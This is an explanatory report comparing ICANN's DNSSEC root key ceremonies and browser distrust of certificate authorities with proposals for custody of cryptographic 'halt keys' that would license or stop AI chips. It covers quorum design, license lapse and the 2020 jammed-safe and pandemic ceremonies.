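# DNSSEC root key ceremonies and certificate authority distrust as models for custody of AI halt keys

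## What is a halt key, and why does it matter who holds it?

A halt key is a private signing key that can stop AI chips from working, either when it is used or when it is withheld. The idea comes from proposals to govern AI through the specialized processors that train and run it. Under these proposals, a chip would contain circuitry that blocks its operation unless an outside body keeps approving it with digital signatures. Whoever controls the signing key would in effect control every chip that checks for those signatures. The halt authority is the body or group that decides on the key's use.

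Nobody yet operates such a key across borders, so there is no record of how well anyone would look after one. But the internet has long records for two comparable problems. Since 2010, ICANN, the nonprofit that coordinates the internet's names and addresses, has held ceremonies to guard the key at the root of the domain name system, the directory that turns a name such as example.org into a numerical address. Browser makers have also stopped trusting several certificate authorities, organizations that vouch for the identity of websites. The best-known cases are the Dutch firm DigiNotar and the American firm Symantec. Few published works compare either practice with the custody of keys for AI chips.

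Companies already have other ways to stop an AI system. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes several, including an OpenAI procedure in which staff must pause a suspicious agent's activity unless they can identify a false alarm within 30 minutes, and a Salesforce product that blocks the credentials an agent needs. These tools only work if the operator wants to stop the system. A halt key is meant for cases where the operator does not want to, or nobody knows who the operator is.

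### Signatures, keys and quorums

Suppose an AI chip, number 7, is in a data center in Nairobi. A company in California designed it, and a halt authority in Geneva, here called the Office, decides whether it may run. Each week the Office sends the data center a message such as "Chip 7 may run until Friday." The chip needs a way to verify that the Office sent the message, because the data center's owner, or a thief who stole the chip, could type the same words.

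Public key cryptography lets Chip 7 check that a message came from the Office and has not been changed. The Office generates a very large secret number, its private key, and easily computes from it a second number, its public key, which it can show to anyone. Nobody should have a practical way to work out the private key from the public key. To sign the message, the Office uses the message and the private key to calculate another number, the signature, which accompanies the message. Chip 7 runs a matching calculation on the message, the signature and the public key, and the check passes only if the private key produced that signature for exactly those words. If the owner changes "Friday" to "December", the check fails. A license is a signed message that lets a chip run for a limited time or amount of work.

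The owner might also save an old license and present it again. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025), the most detailed public design for a chip lock, prevents this by having the hardware generate a new random number for each request. The license must contain that number, so an old license won't work.

All of this assumes that the chip has the right public key. If the owner could replace the Office's public key with one of their own, they could sign their own licenses. The manufacturer therefore has to install the key where the owner cannot alter it, and Petrie would hardwire it into the circuit. A public key that software or a chip accepts without further proof is a trust anchor, and the chip, browser or other device that checks signatures against it is the relying party. The holder of one key can also use it to authorize another. The Office might lock its main private key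 in a vault and use it a few times a year to sign a statement authorizing a second key to sign licenses for the next three months. Chip 7 would then check two signatures in a chain, starting from the anchor. Both the domain name system and the web's certificates use chains of this kind.

Under this arrangement, the chip contains no secret. Someone who takes chip 7 apart finds only a public key, which can't unlock anything. The private key is held in Geneva, and it controls every chip with the same anchor.

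The Office therefore needs somewhere safe to keep the private key. An intruder could copy the key from an ordinary computer, and the copy would work as well as the original. A hardware security module (HSM) is a tamper-resistant device that stores the key and uses it to sign messages internally, without revealing it. This protects the key from being copied, but anyone who can operate the device can still make it sign any message they like.

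The usual remedy for that problem is a quorum. The Office could give smart cards to five people and set up the HSM to sign only when three of the cards are present. Each of the five is a keyholder, and the quorum is three out of five, or in general m out of n. It would then take three corrupt keyholders to issue a license on their own, and three absent ones to prevent one from being issued.

No amount of cryptography lets the chip determine why a license was signed. Chip 7 cannot distinguish a license that the Office issued after careful review from one that a burglar made with a stolen key or one that three keyholders signed under threat. The differences all lie in what people did before the license reached the chip.

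### Halt by order and halt by lapse

The Office could stop chip 7 in two ways. It could send a signed command to stop, which is halt by order, or it could send no new license and let the current one run out, which is halt by lapse. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) calls lapse-based schemes offline licensing and describes chips that perform operations only if they hold a license to do so.

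Designers prefer halt by lapse because the most worrying chips are likely to be where a stop command can't reach them. Suppose thieves move chip 7 to a metal-lined room with no internet connection. Under halt by order, it would never receive the command and would run for as long as the hardware lasts. It would stop under halt by lapse, because the renewals it needs to keep running couldn't reach it either. Petrie gives this reason for building a "deadman's switch", since there is no reliable way to send an "off" signal to shielded, disconnected chips in unknown places.

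The drawback is that an innocent failure looks the same as a deliberate halt. A cut cable or a broken server in Geneva would eventually stop a law-abiding data center too. Petrie proposes licenses that last long enough, for instance some days, to restore contact by another route, such as a satellite link or a hand-carried storage device. But longer licenses also give rule-breakers more time. If the Office decides on Monday that chip 7 must stop, a license good until Friday lets it run for four more days, whereas a command could stop a connected chip at once. A design could use both methods.

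| Event | Halt by order | Halt by lapse |
|---|---|---|
| Someone shields the chip from all messages | It keeps running | It stops when its license runs out |
| A thief copies the key | The thief can stop any chip the command reaches | The thief can license any chip with the matching anchor |
| Someone destroys every copy of the key | Nobody can stop the chips | The chips stop, permanently |
| The keyholders refuse to sign | The chips keep running | The chips stop |

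Petrie works through blocked messages, theft and destruction for the lapse design. The remaining entries are inferences from what silence means in each design. The last row matters most for custody. A keyholder who wants to stop the Nairobi chip has to persuade enough colleagues to sign under halt by order, but to stay away under halt by lapse.

### The two dangers

Someone may steal or misuse the key to license forbidden work. In a lapse design, according to Petrie, a thief could issue unlimited valid licenses and bypass the off-switch completely, however well the chips resist physical attack. A flaw in the signature algorithm that let an attacker forge licenses would have the same effect. Key theft may also go unnoticed for a long time, because the Office still has its key and the thief's licenses pass every check. Unless someone keeps an independent count of licenses and chips, the only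 evidence is a chip running where it should not be.

The opposite danger is that somebody uses the key, or withholds it, to switch off chips whose owners have done nothing wrong. Petrie makes it a separate design goal to stop attackers from exploiting the locks to block legitimate use. The worst case in Petrie's analysis is the destruction of every copy of the key, which would permanently disable the chips. The harm would be obvious immediately, but that does little to help a hospital or bank that runs its services on those chips.

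Measures against one danger tend to increase the other. Petrie recommends encrypted backups in several locations so that nobody can destroy the key, but each backup is one more place to steal it from. Petrie also recommends requiring a quorum of independent parties so that no single thief or traitor can use the key, but the more signatures a license requires, the fewer people it takes to block one. Petrie's third recommendation, separate keys for separate batches of chips, limits how much a thief gains from any one key but creates more keys to guard.

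These safeguards mostly protect against outsiders. It is harder to protect against a halt authority that misuses its own key, or a government that pressures it. An HSM doesn't stop misuse by the people authorized to operate it, and a quorum helps only if its members are independent of one another. Petrie leaves the question of who should authorize chips outside the paper's scope but mentions two candidates in a footnote, domestic regulators and countries that belong to an international agreement. These would lead to very different systems. A regulator's key would put every chip that depends on it under one state's law, wherever the chip runs.

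### Why borders make it harder

A handful of firms make the world's AI hardware. O'Gara and colleagues name Nvidia for chip design, TSMC for fabrication and ASML, among others, for manufacturing equipment, and note that these companies are mostly in countries allied with the United States. They also report that high-end data center AI chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced as of 2023. This concentration helps regulators, because a lock that a few companies install would reach nearly all frontier AI development and little else. It also means that buyers elsewhere get the chip's trust anchor from a foreign supplier, probably one overseen by a foreign government.

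In the case of chip 7, if the United States had legal power over the Office, Kenya would have to consider that a trade dispute, a sanctions decision or a war could end its licenses. Some advocates have a similar use in mind. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that if chips could reliably report their location, officials could deactivate those that turn up in export-controlled countries, and companies could keep selling to third countries instead of facing wider export bans. That would benefit Kenya, but it would also show that somebody abroad can turn Kenyan chips off.

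Theft and misuse are also more serious risks when more than one country is involved. Petrie's most demanding threat model is a state that has physical possession of the chips, openly tries to unlock them, and may have helped design or manufacture them. If such a state also hosted a keyholder, it could pressure that person, which would be easier than attacking the hardware. A government that held a halt key alone could license its own forbidden projects while stopping everyone else's. O'Gara and colleagues argue that the power to enforce limits would build confidence in mutual compliance and so encourage countries to cooperate. That argument holds where each side can be sure that the limits bind the other, but if only one side holds the key, the other side has no such assurance.

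### Where chip locking stands in late 2026

Chip locks exist as proposals. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research group, proposed chips that need a valid "operating license" to run. According to Axios, the group holds that versions of the technology already exist but need hardening against sophisticated attack, and that countries with access to such chips would have to coordinate to ensure that all cutting-edge chips carry the mechanism. Petrie's design, which spreads thousands of small locks across each chip, followed in 2025. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviews the field from an engineer's point of view, including a proposal by Ramiah and colleagues for a "Global Compute Pause Button" that combines offline licensing with a registry of chips. Ansari concludes that the mechanisms international schemes depend on "do not yet exist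 at governance grade". The review cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop the feature, and that it would take four more years for enough of the world's chips to have it.

Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, has rejected kill switches. Its chief security officer wrote on the company's blog in August 2025 that its chips do not and should not have them, days after China's internet regulator summoned the company over suspected backdoors in its H20 chip. Nvidia has gone further on tracking. On November 30, 2026, it announced that it would require cloud providers outside the United States that specialize in AI computing to use Fleet Intelligence, a tool customers use to verify the identity and location of their chips for American audits. The tool already covers more than 100,000 data center processors. Knowing where a chip is does not make it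 possible to stop it, but a halt authority would need much the same information to decide which chips to license.

Lawmakers in Washington have drawn a similar line. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require ways to detect smuggling of advanced chips. It passed a committee vote on March 26, 2026, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026). That month the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the bill's tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, has since said that Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could do the tracking, according to MIT Technology Review and Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia did not respond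 to requests to confirm his account.

In June 2026, Representative Bill Huizenga offered a version of the chip security text for the annual defense bill. Under one clause of *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), nothing in the section directs the Commerce Department to require a mechanism that may hinder a chip's functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism" (geofencing would disable a chip outside a permitted area). The clause does not ban these mechanisms, so a company could still choose to build one. Another clause exempts chips inside the United States from the section's requirements, and foreign buyers would immediately notice this difference in treatment if tracking ever grew into licensing.

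By December 4, the Chip Security Act and two other export measures had cleared their last political hurdle for inclusion in the defense bill (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*), but none was yet law. In July, China had protested the plan to add the three measures to the bill (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). If export limits and tracking draw this response, a foreign-held key that could switch chips off would presumably draw a stronger one.

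No internationally held halt key exists. Ansari describes international proposals for governing computing power as conceptual or in early negotiation, and the technical designs do not specify who would belong to a halt authority.

### What each precedent is a model of

ICANN's root ceremony is a model for guarding a key. DNSSEC relies on one private key at the top of the domain name system, and ICANN has to protect it from thieves and from its own staff while still using it on schedule. It does this with hardware security modules in secure rooms, keyholders from many countries and a public record of each use. In the running example, the Office in Geneva decides which of these methods to use.

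Distrust is a browser maker's decision to stop accepting some or all of a certificate authority's certificates. It is a model for how to stop relying on a key when guarding it has failed, or when its holder has lost the confidence of those who depend on it. The browser maker does not need to recover the authority's private key or get its consent. It changes the list of authorities its own software accepts, and the software then rejects the distrusted certificates even if the authority keeps signing them. For chip 7, the equivalent would be a way to stop accepting the Office's signatures and accept someone else's, which is difficult if the Office's public key is built into the circuit.

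## How is control of the DNS root key divided?

The root key signs only a short list of other keys, and every DNSSEC check that starts at the root depends on that list.

When someone types example.org into a browser, a shared computer called a resolver looks up the site's numerical address. The resolver asks a root server which machines handle .org, then asks one of those machines about example.org. In the original domain name system, resolvers couldn't tell genuine answers from forged ones, so an attacker on the path between a resolver and a server could send users to a false site. Domain Name System Security Extensions (DNSSEC) add signatures that resolvers can check.

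A resolver starts from its trust anchor, the public half of the root key. It needs this anchor, which IANA publishes, to get secure answers from the root (Bailey and Hoffman, 2025). IANA, the Internet Assigned Numbers Authority, is a set of record-keeping functions that ICANN oversees. The resolver uses the anchor to check the root key's signature on a list of keys that includes the zone signing key. It then uses the zone signing key to check the root zone, the file that lists top-level domains such as .org. That file includes a fingerprint of .org's key, which lets the resolver check the data from .org's servers, and so on down to example.org.

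Two organizations hold the private keys at the top of this chain. ICANN's *DNSSEC Practice Statement for the Root Zone KSK Operator* (2025), the eighth edition of its published rules, assigns the root key to Public Technical Identifiers (PTI), an ICANN affiliate that uses ICANN's staff and premises. PTI also reviews requests to change the root zone. Verisign, an American company, enters the approved changes, signs the zone with the zone signing key and sends the signed zone to the 12 organizations that run the root servers. Duane Wessels, a Verisign engineer, writes in CircleID's *Verisign’s Role in Securing the DNS Through Key Signing Ceremonies* (2023) that most zones have a single operator for both keys.

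Verisign signs the root zone daily with a largely automatic system, so the zone signing key has to be available to working computers. Verisign replaces this key every three months, and resolvers need no update when it does. PTI can keep the root key offline in a safe for most of the year because it signs the lists of keys in advance. But replacing the root key requires updating the trust anchor in every resolver that checks signatures. ICANN first replaced the root key after eight years, and *The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover*, by Wessels and Arends, gave October 2026 as the date for completing the next change.

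The split does not give PTI a veto over what Verisign signs. Once PTI has signed a quarter's lists, Verisign could sign false data with the zone signing key for the rest of that quarter. Nobody at a ceremony would see it, because the people there approve Verisign's key without reviewing how Verisign will use it. Similarly, if the Office in Geneva used two keys, whoever ran the working key would decide each week whether chip 7 got a license.

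### Who holds what

PTI keeps the root key in HSMs at two duplicate sites, in El Segundo, California, and Culpeper, Virginia. The key leaves the HSMs only in encrypted form, for backup or transfer to another HSM. Each site has a ceremony room with a cage that contains two safes. The equipment safe holds the HSMs, and the credentials safe holds deposit boxes with the smart cards that activate an HSM.

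IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Procedure* (2022) spreads access to all this over several roles:

| Role | Number | Who serves | What the person controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ceremony Administrator | At least 2 per site | PTI or ICANN personnel | Entry to the rooms, together with a witness; the guard key, which every deposit box needs |
| Internal Witness | At least 2 per site | PTI or ICANN personnel | Entry to the rooms, together with an administrator |
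| Safe Security Controller 1 | 2 per site | PTI or ICANN personnel | Combination of the equipment safe |
| Safe Security Controller 2 | 2 per site | PTI or ICANN personnel | Combination of the credentials safe |
| Crypto Officer | 7 per site | Outside volunteers | Physical key to one deposit box |
| Recovery Key Share Holder | 7 in total | Outside volunteers | One share of the key that decrypts the backups |

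The Trusted Community Representatives are the Crypto Officers and the Recovery Key Share Holders. Nobody may hold both roles, and a Crypto Officer may serve only one site. ICANN also bars anyone involved in accessing the root key from being involved in accessing the zone signing key.

ICANN's practice statement requires at least seven trusted persons to use the root key: one administrator, one internal witness, one controller for each of the two safes, and three of the site's seven Crypto Officers. Other documents give higher numbers because they count more of the participants. The 2022 procedure calls for nine at a signing, adding a second witness and a system administrator who handles equipment failures. ICANN has also said publicly that a ceremony needs at least a dozen people, including some who grant access to the building remotely.

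Around 50 experts take part directly in the ceremonies, according to ICANN. News stories often describe seven people who hold the keys to the internet, presumably because the volunteers form three groups of seven. A Crypto Officer's key opens a deposit box only when the administrator also turns the guard key. The box is inside a safe whose combination the officer doesn't know, in a cage that the officer can't enter without an escort. The card in the box needs two more cards to work. *29th DNSSEC Root Signing Ceremony* (Kolkman, 2017) describes helping to open the box as one of a Crypto Officer's two responsibilities. The volunteers never handle the cryptographic key itself, according to a serving Crypto Officer in APNIC's *Signing the root in public* (2025). ICANN staff operate the equipment while the volunteers watch.

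So the seven Crypto Officers at a site could not use the root key without ICANN's staff, even if all of them conspired. The staff depend less on the officers, because the 2022 procedure includes steps for forcing a deposit box open when an officer's key is unavailable. The procedure requires an administrator, an internal witness, a controller of the credentials safe and one Crypto Officer to attend, but the lock does not enforce the officer's presence. The cards inside the box have little other protection, since IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) sets the same PIN, 11223344, for all of them and publishes it. A participant in a technical discussion on an ICANN mailing list wrote that the electronic keys that replace the cards for a newer type of HSM would have no PIN.

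ICANN has good reason to be able to open the boxes, because its volunteers can fall ill or miss flights, and under the 2022 procedure they have no contractual duty to turn up. But three cards are enough to activate the HSM, no matter who took them out of the boxes. The Crypto Officers make it hard for a few insiders to use the key secretly. They would be a much weaker obstacle if ICANN's management decided to use the key without them and accepted that people would find out.

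### One ceremony in order

A month or two before the ceremony, Verisign generates a key signing request, a file containing the public keys for the coming quarter, and sends it to IANA over an authenticated connection. ICANN's staff write a script listing every step.

On the day of the ceremony, an administrator and an internal witness must open the ceremony room together, and neither can stay inside alone. They escort everyone else, including the Crypto Officers, the safe controllers, the Verisign representative and any outside observers.

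**Opening the safes.** The administrator and witness then unlock the cage. One controller opens the credentials safe. Each Crypto Officer in turn opens a deposit box with the administrator and takes out a sealed bag containing the officer's card. The other controller opens the equipment safe so the staff can take out an HSM. The participants check the seals and serial numbers on the bags. The bags are designed to show if anyone has opened them, and ICANN could no longer trust the contents of a bag that was damaged or missing.

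To activate the HSM, the staff start a laptop from a read-only DVD and connect it to the HSM. Neither device ever connects to a network. The administrator sets the laptop's clock by hand. Three Crypto Officers' cards then go into the HSM one at a time, and the root key is ready to use after the third. Under the 2025 policy, a quorum of officers must stay while the HSM is active, so they can't hand over their cards and leave.

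To check Verisign's request, the administrator plugs in a USB drive with Verisign's file. The signing program first checks that the zone signing key has signed its own entry, which proves that Verisign has the matching private key. It then calculates a hash of the file, a fingerprint that changes completely if anyone alters a single character. Long strings of digits are easy to misread, so the program turns the hash into 32 English words. Wessels gives an example that starts "ringbolt sardonic preshrunk dinosaur". A Verisign representative shows identification and proof of employment, then reads out the words calculated from the file that Verisign sent, and everyone else compares them with the words on the screen.

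If an intruder had replaced Verisign's key with another one on the web server or the USB drive, the words would not match. The check would not help if someone had already stolen Verisign's private key, because the file would be genuine and its words would match.

**Signing.** The administrator tells the program to proceed, and the HSM signs the lists of keys. The program saves the signed lists to a USB drive. IANA sends them to Verisign, usually the next day, and Verisign checks them and loads them into its own system.

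Crypto Officers' cards switch the HSM off as well as on, and ICANN prefers to use different cards for each. Staff must then seal the HSM and the cards in new numbered bags and return them to the safes before the participants can leave. Staff also copy the logs and store one set off-site.

A typical ceremony takes three to four hours, according to IANA's *Common Questions on Trusted Community Representatives*. When something unexpected happens, the administrator consults the internal witness, decides what to do and records an exception. In LACNIC's *DNS Root Key Signing* (2025), exceptions are common enough that a Crypto Officer welcomed that April's ceremony as the first without one since the officer joined two years earlier.

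### Rebuilding the key from backup

PTI keeps encrypted copies of the root key in the equipment safes. A separate key decrypts them, and ICANN has split that key into seven shares, any five of which can reconstruct it. Each Recovery Key Share Holder has one share on a smart card, usually kept in a bank deposit box near home. If PTI could not restore the root key from a working HSM, the holders would have to bring their cards to one of the sites. Newer HSMs protect their backups with a "domain key" instead, and rebuilding that key takes five of seven share holders or Crypto Officers.

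Five share holders could not produce the root key on their own, because they would also need an encrypted copy of it. To reach a copy, they would need an administrator, an internal witness and a controller of the equipment safe. ICANN's staff hold the copies but cannot decrypt them without five shares.

ICANN does not explain why recovery takes five people and signing takes three, but the difference makes sense. A signing has to succeed every quarter, and with a high threshold, illness or cancelled flights would soon prevent one. PTI has never planned to use the backups routinely, so a missing share holder doesn't delay signing while the HSMs work. The risk is that shares disappear unnoticed over the years. IANA therefore asks each holder for an annual photograph of the share with a secret phrase, and would start planning to divide the key again if more than one share went missing. Under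 IANA's *Trusted Community Representative Roles*, each holder also travels to a ceremony every five years so that staff can test or update the card. In an emergency, both kinds of volunteer should expect about 48 to 72 hours' notice.

### How long the signatures last

Each ceremony covers one calendar quarter and must take place at least 33 days before that quarter starts. ICANN divides the quarter into nine slots of 10 days, stretching the last one if the quarter is longer than 90 days. The HSM signs a separate list of keys for each slot, and each signature is valid for 21 days. CircleID reproduces the dates for the last quarter of 2022:

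| Slot | Signature starts | Signature expires | Zone signing keys on the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | October 1 | October 22 | Previous and current |
| 2 | October 11 | November 1 | Current |
| 3 | October 21 | November 11 | Current |
| 4 | October 31 | November 21 | Current |
| 5 | November 10 | December 1 | Current |
| 6 | November 20 | December 11 | Current |
| 7 | November 30 | December 21 | Current |
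| 8 | December 10 | December 31 | Current |
| 9 | December 20 | January 10 | Current and next |

Verisign publishes one list at a time. The signatures' validity periods overlap so that a list stored by a resolver near the end of a slot remains valid, and so that a short delay in publishing the next list does no harm. The first and last slots carry two zone signing keys because resolvers need time to fetch the new key before Verisign stops using the old one.

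Short-lived signatures, rather than one signed list for the whole quarter, limit the damage if someone steals the zone signing key, because the thief can deceive resolvers only while the root key's signature on that key is valid. ICANN treats signatures for future slots as confidential because a thief who had those as well could continue for months.

The signatures will run out if the ceremonies stop. ICANN held a ceremony on November 12, 2026 to sign for the first quarter of 2027, according to IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 63*. Under the rules above, the ninth signature for that quarter starts on March 22 and expires on April 12. If that were the last ceremony, Verisign could publish the root zone normally through the end of March, but the root would stop validating on April 12, five months after the signing.

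Resolvers that check signatures would then be unable to verify the zone signing key or anything that depends on it. Their users would get errors even for names whose owners never adopted DNSSEC, because these resolvers need signed data from parent zones to confirm that a domain is unsigned. Resolvers that don't check signatures would keep working, and operators of the others could restore service by turning the checks off. This has the structure of a halt by lapse, although DNSSEC's designers were not trying to build an off-switch. Unlike a resolver, a locked AI chip would have no setting that let its owner turn off the checks.

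The 33 days allow for the case in which staff open the safes and find that the root key is gone. PTI undertakes to create a new key within 48 hours and then give operators at least 30 days to install the new trust anchor, which adds up to 32 days and leaves one to spare. In practice the margin is wider, because the ninth signature lasts roughly 10 days into the following quarter and ICANN usually signs earlier than it has to. In 2026 the February ceremony (IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 60*) came 49 days before its quarter began, the April ceremony (IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 61*) 62 days, and the August (IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 62*) and November ceremonies 50 days each.

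PTI can also sign further ahead when it has reason to think people won't be able to meet. Normally no signature may expire more than 180 days in the future. In a disaster, PTI can make extra signatures and store them securely until they come within that limit, if Verisign consents and executives on both sides approve. The extra signatures make a lapse less likely, but PTI must protect them as well as the key.

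### Choosing and checking the volunteers

Anyone outside PTI, ICANN and Verisign can apply to become a Trusted Community Representative. IANA's *Criteria for Trusted Community Representatives* asks for integrity, sound judgment and an understanding of the domain name system, but not for deep technical expertise. IANA wants the group to be diverse in geography, culture and experience. Its staff review the applications when a place becomes vacant, so the organization that the volunteers watch over also selects them. IANA publishes the names and countries of those it picks, but keeps the deliberations private.

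As of November 2026, IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives* lists 14 Crypto Officers, seven Recovery Key Share Holders and 12 already screened backups. The work is unpaid, though IANA offers to cover travel costs. A Crypto Officer usually attends one or two ceremonies a year, and IANA can dismiss an officer who attends none. IANA asks more than three officers to attend each ceremony in case someone can't get there.

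Before giving anyone a trusted role, ICANN checks their past employment, references, highest or most relevant degree and, where national law allows, credit and financial records. It repeats the checks at least every five years. The checks could well expose a false résumé or serious debts, but they are less suited to finding out whether a government could pressure the person. Such pressure would matter more for someone who helped control other countries' AI chips.

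Turnover is slow by design. Crypto Officers can face mandatory retirement after five years, but IANA replaces at most one per scheduled ceremony, and the resigning officer has to stay until a successor is ready. One of the current Crypto Officers and three of the share holders have served since 2010. Long-serving volunteers know the procedure well enough to notice when something is wrong, but they also have years to become friendly with the staff they observe. The retirement rule for Crypto Officers is presumably meant to limit this, though share holders have no term limit.

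### Witnesses and auditors

IANA broadcasts the ceremonies live, admits a small number of observers in person and recommends reading the draft script first, according to its *Root KSK Ceremony 59*. The archive for the November 2026 ceremony contains the proposed script, an annotated copy, footage from three cameras and the laptop and HSM logs. It also contains the laptop's operating system and its hash, so outside programmers can examine the software used in the ceremony. The archive has four signing logs because the participants also signed alternative lists in case ICANN had to delay or reverse its replacement of the root key.

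ICANN considers chain of custody the most important principle of the process. A root key is only useful if people are confident that nobody has copied it, and a recording of one ceremony can't show what happened during the previous three months. The sealed bags are meant to provide evidence about that period. If a bag still has its seal and its recorded number, the HSM inside has probably not left it since the last ceremony. The building also has sensors and armed guards, and the HSM erases its data if someone tries to open it. People watching the video can check the bag numbers, but they have to trust the people in the room to notice a skillfully repaired seal.

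An independent accounting firm audits the system every year. Its staff may not take part in controlling the key, and the firm must also be independent of Verisign's auditor. IANA (2026) reported that the audit for the year to November 30, 2025 was the sixteenth in a row without an exception. The Crypto Officer who saw exceptions at most ceremonies was using the word differently, to mean a recorded departure from the script. To an auditor, an exception is a control that did not work as described. If an administrator deals with a jammed lock according to the rules, that is an exception at the ceremony but not in the audit.

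The audit examines only ICANN's own assertion that its controls met set criteria for security, availability and processing integrity, as in ICANN's *System and Organization Controls Report* for the year to November 2023. ICANN pays for the audit, and its management decides how to correct any failings, with advice from the auditor. Grant Thornton separately audited Verisign's part of the system for 2025 (Verisign's *System and Organization Controls (SOC) for Service Organizations*). Neither audit assesses whether the right organizations hold the keys.

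### The one-in-a-million claim

ICANN designed the combinations of people in these roles so that the probability of finding a group that would collude to get past these protections is less than one in a million, assuming that 5% of trusted persons are dishonest. The practice statement calls this a binomial probability but does not show the calculation. It also gives no evidence for the 5% figure, which applies to people who have passed a background check.

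In a binomial calculation, every administrator, controller and Crypto Officer has the same 5% chance of being dishonest, independent of the others. This is reasonable for individuals who might each be tempted to cheat on their own, and it explains why adding people from different roles lowers the probability so quickly.

But conspirators recruit each other, and an attacker who wanted the key would target the people easiest to bribe or threaten. The staff roles are especially far from independent, because the administrator, the internal witness and both safe controllers work for PTI or ICANN. An instruction from management or a court order to the organization could reach all four at once, and the calculation doesn't account for the possibility that they would comply without being dishonest.

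## How has root key custody held up under strain?

The root zone's signatures have never lapsed. IANA's *Key Signing Ceremonies*, a dated list of every ceremony since June 2010, shows that ICANN has produced signatures for every quarter. But in 2020 ICANN twice failed to hold a ceremony as planned, first because of a jammed safe and then because of the pandemic. It has also discarded a new root key before using it, and it postponed its first replacement of the root key by a year because it couldn't tell whether resolvers were ready.

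All of these problems affected availability, and outsiders could see them. Nobody has reported the theft of a root key, but a theft would be much harder to notice than a jammed safe. A thief could use a copied key against a few chosen victims who might never find out. IANA reports sixteen clean audits, but these can't prove that no copy exists.

### The safe that would not open

On February 11, 2020, the day before ceremony 40, staff doing routine maintenance in El Segundo found that they could not open one of the two safes, which led to the first postponement of a ceremony in ten years. IANA's *Root Key Signing Key ceremony postponed* (2020) said that the contents were in no danger and that the ceremony could move to the duplicate site in Culpeper if necessary.

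A locksmith started work that Friday. IANA hoped to hold the ceremony on Saturday morning, California time, but drilling out the safe's lock took 20 hours, according to The Register's *Internet root keymasters must think they're cursed* (2020). IANA staff guarded the site in shifts, and the visiting participants spent three extra nights in hotels. IANA's head, Davies (2020), announced in *Root KSK Ceremony 40 scheduled for 0000 UTC* that by Saturday afternoon the safe was open and the locksmith was fitting a new lock. The ceremony began just over three days late.

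No internet user would have noticed the delay, because the existing signatures lasted until about April 11. Under ICANN's present 33-day rule, 12 days still remained. The 20 hours needed to open the safe are also mildly reassuring about secrecy, since a burglar with a drill would presumably have needed about as long. But an office that opened its safe once a week to sign one-week licenses would have lost nearly half its margin to a lock failure like this one.

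### Signing without the keyholders

Ceremony 41 was due in Culpeper on April 23, 2020. ICANN deliberately chooses volunteers who live far apart, and that spring few of them could travel. On March 31, Davies (2020) told a technical mailing list in *Contingency plans for the next Root KSK Ceremony* that IANA was not highly confident of reaching its normal quorum. Some participants had withdrawn for personal reasons, others faced government or company restrictions, and others had no flights.

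The existing signatures would run out in July. Murphy (2020) reported in *Coronavirus could cause “high risk of widespread outages”, ICANN says* that ICANN's board saw a "high risk of widespread outages" if no ceremony took place. According to Digital Watch's *ICANN announced modified DNS root zone key-signing key ceremony* (2020), the board considered four options, the last of which was to suspend signing of the root zone.

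To reach the smart cards without the volunteers present, IANA considered having three Crypto Officers send in the keys to their deposit boxes or having a locksmith drill the boxes open. Myasoedov (2020) objected on a mailing list that using the cards without the volunteers there would "shatter confidence" in the arrangement. IANA replied, in another message in *Contingency plans for the next Root KSK Ceremony*, that trust should rest on several overlapping controls. It said that if people thought trust depended on the volunteers, IANA had either explained the other controls badly or needed to do more. Myasoedov treated the volunteers' presence as a condition for using the key, while IANA treated it as one safeguard among several, and both positions are reasonable.

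On April 16, the board members present voted unanimously to approve a modified ceremony, according to ICANN (2020). Four Crypto Officers each wrapped their deposit-box key in opaque material, sealed it in a tamper-evident bag and sent it to a different staff member in the Los Angeles area. The staff left the bags sealed until the ceremony, so that each officer could check over the video stream that the key had arrived in the same condition as when it was sent. Afterward, the staff returned the keys separately by courier.

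IANA moved the ceremony to El Segundo because its staff live nearby. Only seven people took part in person, as planned in ICANN's *Conducting a Key Signing Ceremony in the Face of COVID-19*, and all were from ICANN or PTI. The volunteers and the independent auditor watched on YouTube, and the volunteers could also raise objections over a private channel.

The officers could therefore still notice misconduct, but they gave up most of their ability to prevent it. An officer who had mailed a key could no longer halt the ceremony by walking out. The officers had consented beforehand, though, and any who distrusted the plan could have refused to send the key. ICANN would then have had to find another officer or drill open that officer's safe deposit box.

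The ceremony also produced nine months of signatures, covering the last two quarters of 2020 and the first of 2021. The plan had been for six months, but ICANN extended it after hearing from the technical community. The last of these signatures would expire almost a year after the ceremony, about twice as far ahead as ICANN's current rules normally allow. To limit the risk, IANA kept the later batches and passed them to Verisign one quarter at a time, as ICANN's *SKR 2020-Q4 Has been Transmitted to Verisign* (2020) records.

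In December 2020 ICANN's board considered contingency plans for a second year (*Contingency Plans for 2021 Key Signing Key Ceremonies*, 2020). Ceremony 42 in February 2021 again produced signatures for three calendar quarters, and the next ceremony was in October. Over those 18 months ICANN needed its keyholders far less often than its normal schedule suggests, because it could stockpile signatures. A halt authority that stockpiled chip licenses would also need its keyholders less often, but any licenses it had already handed out would delay a halt that relied on letting them lapse.

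### A key that ICANN never used

After the first change of root key in 2018, ICANN planned to replace the key every three years. The pandemic prevented a replacement in 2021. PTI generated a successor, KSK-2023, at ceremony 49 on April 27, 2023, and copied it to the other site in July. But the HSMs that held it had reached the end of their manufacturer's support, as Wessels and Arends explain, so ICANN abandoned KSK-2023, bought HSMs from another vendor and generated KSK-2024 a year after the first attempt.

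| Root key | Generated | Signed the root zone | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| KSK-2010 | June 16, 2010 | July 2010 to October 2018 | Revoked in 2019 |
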